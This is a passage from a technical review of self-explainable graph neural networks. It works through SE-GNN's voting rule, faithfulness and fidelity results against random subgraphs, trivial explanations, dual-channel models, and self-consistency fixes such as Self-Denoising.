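The self-explainable GNN that Dai and Wang proposed, SE-GNN, classifies a node by comparing it with nodes whose labels are known:

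1. A small network turns each node's features into a vector, and one layer of message passing adds information from its neighbours.
2. SE-GNN measures how similar the node's vector is to that of each labelled node.
3. It compares their surroundings. Each edge within two steps of the node is paired with the most similar edge around the labelled node, and the similarities of the pairs are averaged.
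4. The overall similarity s is a weighted average of the two, with equal weights in the experiments.
5. The K most similar labelled nodes vote on the class, each with a weight proportional to e^s.

Suppose K is 3 and the nearest labelled nodes have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their votes are 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22. If the first two belong to class A and the third to class B, SE-GNN gives class A a probability of 0.78. The explanation lists the three nodes with their similarities and matched edges.

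Dai and Wang argue that this design reduces the risk of misrepresentation. Their argument is sound for the votes, because the prediction is calculated only from them and a reader can check the sum. But the similarities come from learned vectors that are as hard to interpret as those of any other GNN.

SE-GNN can also produce an explanation subgraph, but the argument is weaker there. It scores each edge by its average similarity to the matching edges around the K chosen nodes. An edge with an equally good match around every labelled node would get a high score, even though it adds the same amount to every similarity and so favours no class.

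SE-GNN was about as accurate as an ordinary GCN on Cora (80.4% against 80.8%) and more accurate on Citeseer (73.8% against 71.9%) and Pubmed (80.0% against 78.4%), so explainability did not clearly reduce accuracy on these datasets.

A more common design trains a selector and a classifier together. The selector scores each edge, the classifier predicts from the graph with those scores as weights, and a penalty limits the selection. GISST, for example, penalises the size of the selection, while GSAT limits the information in it. The selection looks faithful by construction because the classifier receives nothing else. However, as with jointly trained explainers for images and text, the classifier could learn to treat the choice of edges as a code for the class.

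### The 2023 comparison with random subgraphs

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested GISST and three models based on prototypes, which are learned examples that the model compares with its input. These were ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, called P and T. The researchers trained each model five times on two sets of molecules and two synthetic datasets. They used Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, calculated from right and wrong answers, and a measure of how much the class probabilities change when the model receives only the explanation:

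unfaithfulness = 1 − e^(−KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities for the whole graph and those for the explanation. A change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3) gives an unfaithfulness of 0.11. As a control, the researchers calculated the same scores for random subgraphs of the same size. In each pair below, the first number is for the model's explanation and the second is for the random subgraph.

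| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) | Fidelity+ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN-P, BBBP | 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| GISST, BBBP | 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| ProtGNN, MUTAG | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| PIGNN-T, BA-2motifs | 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
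| PIGNN-P, BA-2motifs | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |

The same model could do well on one dataset and badly on another. PIGNN-P beat the random subgraphs on all three measures for BBBP but did worse than them on all three for BA-2motifs. ProtGNN's perfect unfaithfulness score on MUTAG means little, because random subgraphs got the same score.

The study reports 14 combinations of model and dataset, leaving out ProtGNN on the synthetic data because it had barely learned those tasks. Random subgraphs did at least as well as the model's own explanation in 5 of the 14 on unfaithfulness, 3 on Fidelity− and 7 on Fidelity+. The explanations were thus better at being sufficient than at being necessary. (The paper's text has these two the wrong way round.)

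Most of these scores depend on how a model treats graph fragments, so some poor results may reflect unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs do not explain PIGNN-P's Fidelity+ of 0.01. When the researchers removed its explanations from the BA-2motifs graphs, the model still classified almost every graph correctly, so it was working normally and its predictions did not require the parts identified as explanations.

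Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype-based models may be faithful at another level. Their predictions follow from similarities to the prototypes, but turning those similarities into a subgraph is inexact. If so, the error comes from translating the explanation for the reader, much as GnnXemplar's sentences lose details of its functions. This defence doesn't apply to GISST, which has no prototypes.

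The choice of faithfulness metric matters for these models too. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can be highly faithful by one common metric and unfaithful by another.

### An explanation with zero faithfulness

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, asked what a selector and classifier learn to output if training succeeds completely. They assumed that the model is always right, that the classifier also labels fragments correctly, and that every edge is either fully included in the explanation or left out. The training loss is then lowest exactly when each explanation is a "trivial explanation", the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph.

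Consider a model that labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge, and apply it to a triangle with edges a, b and c. Edge a alone is still positive, and nothing smaller is, so a is a trivial explanation. Faithfulness combines two quantities:

sufficiency = e^(−share of changes to the rest of the graph that alter the label)

necessity = 1 − e^(−share of changes to the explanation that alter the label)

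Changing b and c never alters the label as long as a remains, so sufficiency is e⁰ = 1. Removing a doesn't alter the label either, because b and c remain, so necessity is 1 − e⁰ = 0. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0), which is zero. An explanation of this prediction has necessity above zero only if it includes every edge in the graph.

This result depends as much on the score as on the explanation. One edge is enough for the label, so the explanation is correct for a user who wants to know what would suffice.

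In a second, more damaging counterexample, another model labels a graph positive only if no node is isolated. The triangle is positive for this model too, and any single edge is again a trivial explanation. Whenever both models label a graph positive, they have the same trivial explanations, so even the explanations of a thousand positive graphs would not show which rule the model was using.

Explanations of negative predictions can be equally unhelpful. In a graph of three nodes where only two are joined by an edge, the third is isolated, so the second model labels the graph negative. But any of the three nodes is isolated when taken alone, so each is a valid trivial explanation.

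The same paper contains the best theoretical defence of self-explainable GNNs. If the label depends only on whether the graph contains a certain pattern, a trivial explanation of a positive graph is also a prime implicant, which means that the label stays the same however much of the rest of the graph is added back, and no smaller part of the explanation has this property. Many chemistry tasks are roughly of this kind. For other rules, prime implicants can be more informative than trivial explanations, but they may be very large, and finding them can require checking the model on every possible subgraph.

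No small subgraph can express a rule about quantities, such as "more red nodes than blue". Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose a Dual-Channel GNN, which adds a simple linear model of the summed node features to the self-explainable GNN. The linear part can learn such rules. On a task that required both a ring and at least two red nodes, adding it raised the accuracy of one self-explainable GNN, SMGNN, from 95% to 100%. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers switched off either part, so the model was using both.

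Adding the second channel changed accuracy (or the equivalent score) by at most two points on five real datasets, but it was less reliable when the data changed. On one altered version of a motif dataset, it lowered SMGNN's accuracy from 62% to 43%, while on another it raised accuracy from 65% to 82%. The subgraph channel keeps the same training objective, so it can still produce trivial explanations.

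### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

A trivial explanation at least contains enough evidence for the label. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure, in which the explanation is plainly unrelated to how the model infers labels. Many self-explainable GNNs can produce such explanations while reaching the lowest possible loss, so better training would not necessarily prevent them.

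Azzolin and colleagues also found that an attacker can plant unfaithful explanations to hide a model's use of sensitive attributes, and that such explanations can arise without an attacker. Most faithfulness metrics can miss them, but a new metric the researchers propose marked them as unfaithful in both cases. An auditor therefore can't assume that a self-explainable GNN's explanations reflect how it makes predictions, especially if its developer has something to hide.

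### Running the model on its own explanation

If an explanation contains the evidence a model used, the model should give the same explanation when it receives only that evidence. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that self-explainable GNNs often do not. On the second run, some selected edges drop out and others come in, and most of these changes affect edges outside the reference explanation.

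*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes to message passing. The selector scores an edge from the vectors of its two end nodes, and those vectors depend on messages from the neighbourhood. The first explanation weakens many of those messages in the second run, so the vectors and scores change too.

They suggest that the model learns a firm high or low score for some edges, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. In line with this, an edge's score on BA-2motifs tended to change more when its neighbours' scores did. With mild penalties on explanation size, this mainly happened to edges outside the motif. Stronger penalties also made the motif's edges unstable, and accuracy fell from 95–97% to 81% at the strongest setting. Forcing explanations to be very short can therefore harm both the explanation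 and the prediction.

Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the scores of unstable edges:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change between runs)

The setting η controls the strength of the adjustment, and negative results become zero. With η = 1, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a new score of 0.4, while a stable edge keeps its score of 0.7 and now ranks higher.

Tai and colleagues tested this on four self-explainable GNNs and four datasets. AUC against the reference explanations rose in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 points, with about 5% more computation. Results for Fidelity− were mixed, and it worsened from 0.4% to 1.2% for a graph attention network on Mutagenicity. Accuracy changed little at first but rose by up to 7.9 points after they briefly retrained the final classifier.

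The gain in AUC shows that the explanations became more plausible. But the model made its original prediction with the first set of scores, including those of the unstable edges. Lowering the unstable edges' scores afterwards hides edges that the classifier used, so the corrected explanation is post-hoc. If the developer passes the new scores to a retrained classifier, the explanation again matches what the classifier receives, but the model has changed.

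A self-consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a selector that keeps only edge A as a code for "house" might well keep A again when it receives A alone.

Other fixes have similar trade-offs. Tai, Zhong and colleagues fine-tune the model to be self-consistent, which improved explanations on several measures without changing the architecture. In an earlier paper, *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025), they found that models trained with different random seeds give different explanations, and proposed combining the explanations of several models. With five models, this takes about 400% more computation, and the combined explanation no longer describes any single model.

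### What removing the auxiliary model achieves

Direct methods avoid both distillation error and the compromises of a selector that uses one set of weights for many graphs. DEGREE also avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs when it calculates its scores. GNNExplainer still uses such inputs, and its objective ignores negative evidence.

A self-explainable GNN keeps the selector but makes it part of the model. The classifier receives only the edges the selector picks, so the explanation correctly shows the classifier's input even if the selector leaves out an important edge. This doesn't establish that the selected edges are evidence for the class, and training the selector and classifier together can lead to selected edges that aren't.

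Some errors come from the goal of finding the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* predicts that its results will extend to many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, because they share this goal. When two parts of a graph each support the same prediction, this goal favors showing only one of them, whether or not the explainer uses a second network.

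Many of the failures may depend on settings a developer controls, but the right settings are hard to find. According to the work on redundancy, penalties that are too weak let irrelevant edges into the explanation, while Tai and colleagues attribute the unrelated explanations found by Azzolin, Teso and colleagues to penalties that are too strong. Developers usually choose settings by accuracy on held-out data, which is not a reliable guide here because a model can be accurate with either kind of bad explanation.

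Self-explainable GNNs are sometimes less accurate than ordinary ones. In the Dual-Channel experiments, GSAT scored about two points lower than an ordinary GNN on three real datasets and one or two points higher on the other two. A more serious limitation is that a self-explainable GNN can explain only itself. A bank that wants to know why its current GNN rejected a customer last month can't find out by training a self-explainable replacement, because the replacement may reject the same customer for a different reason.
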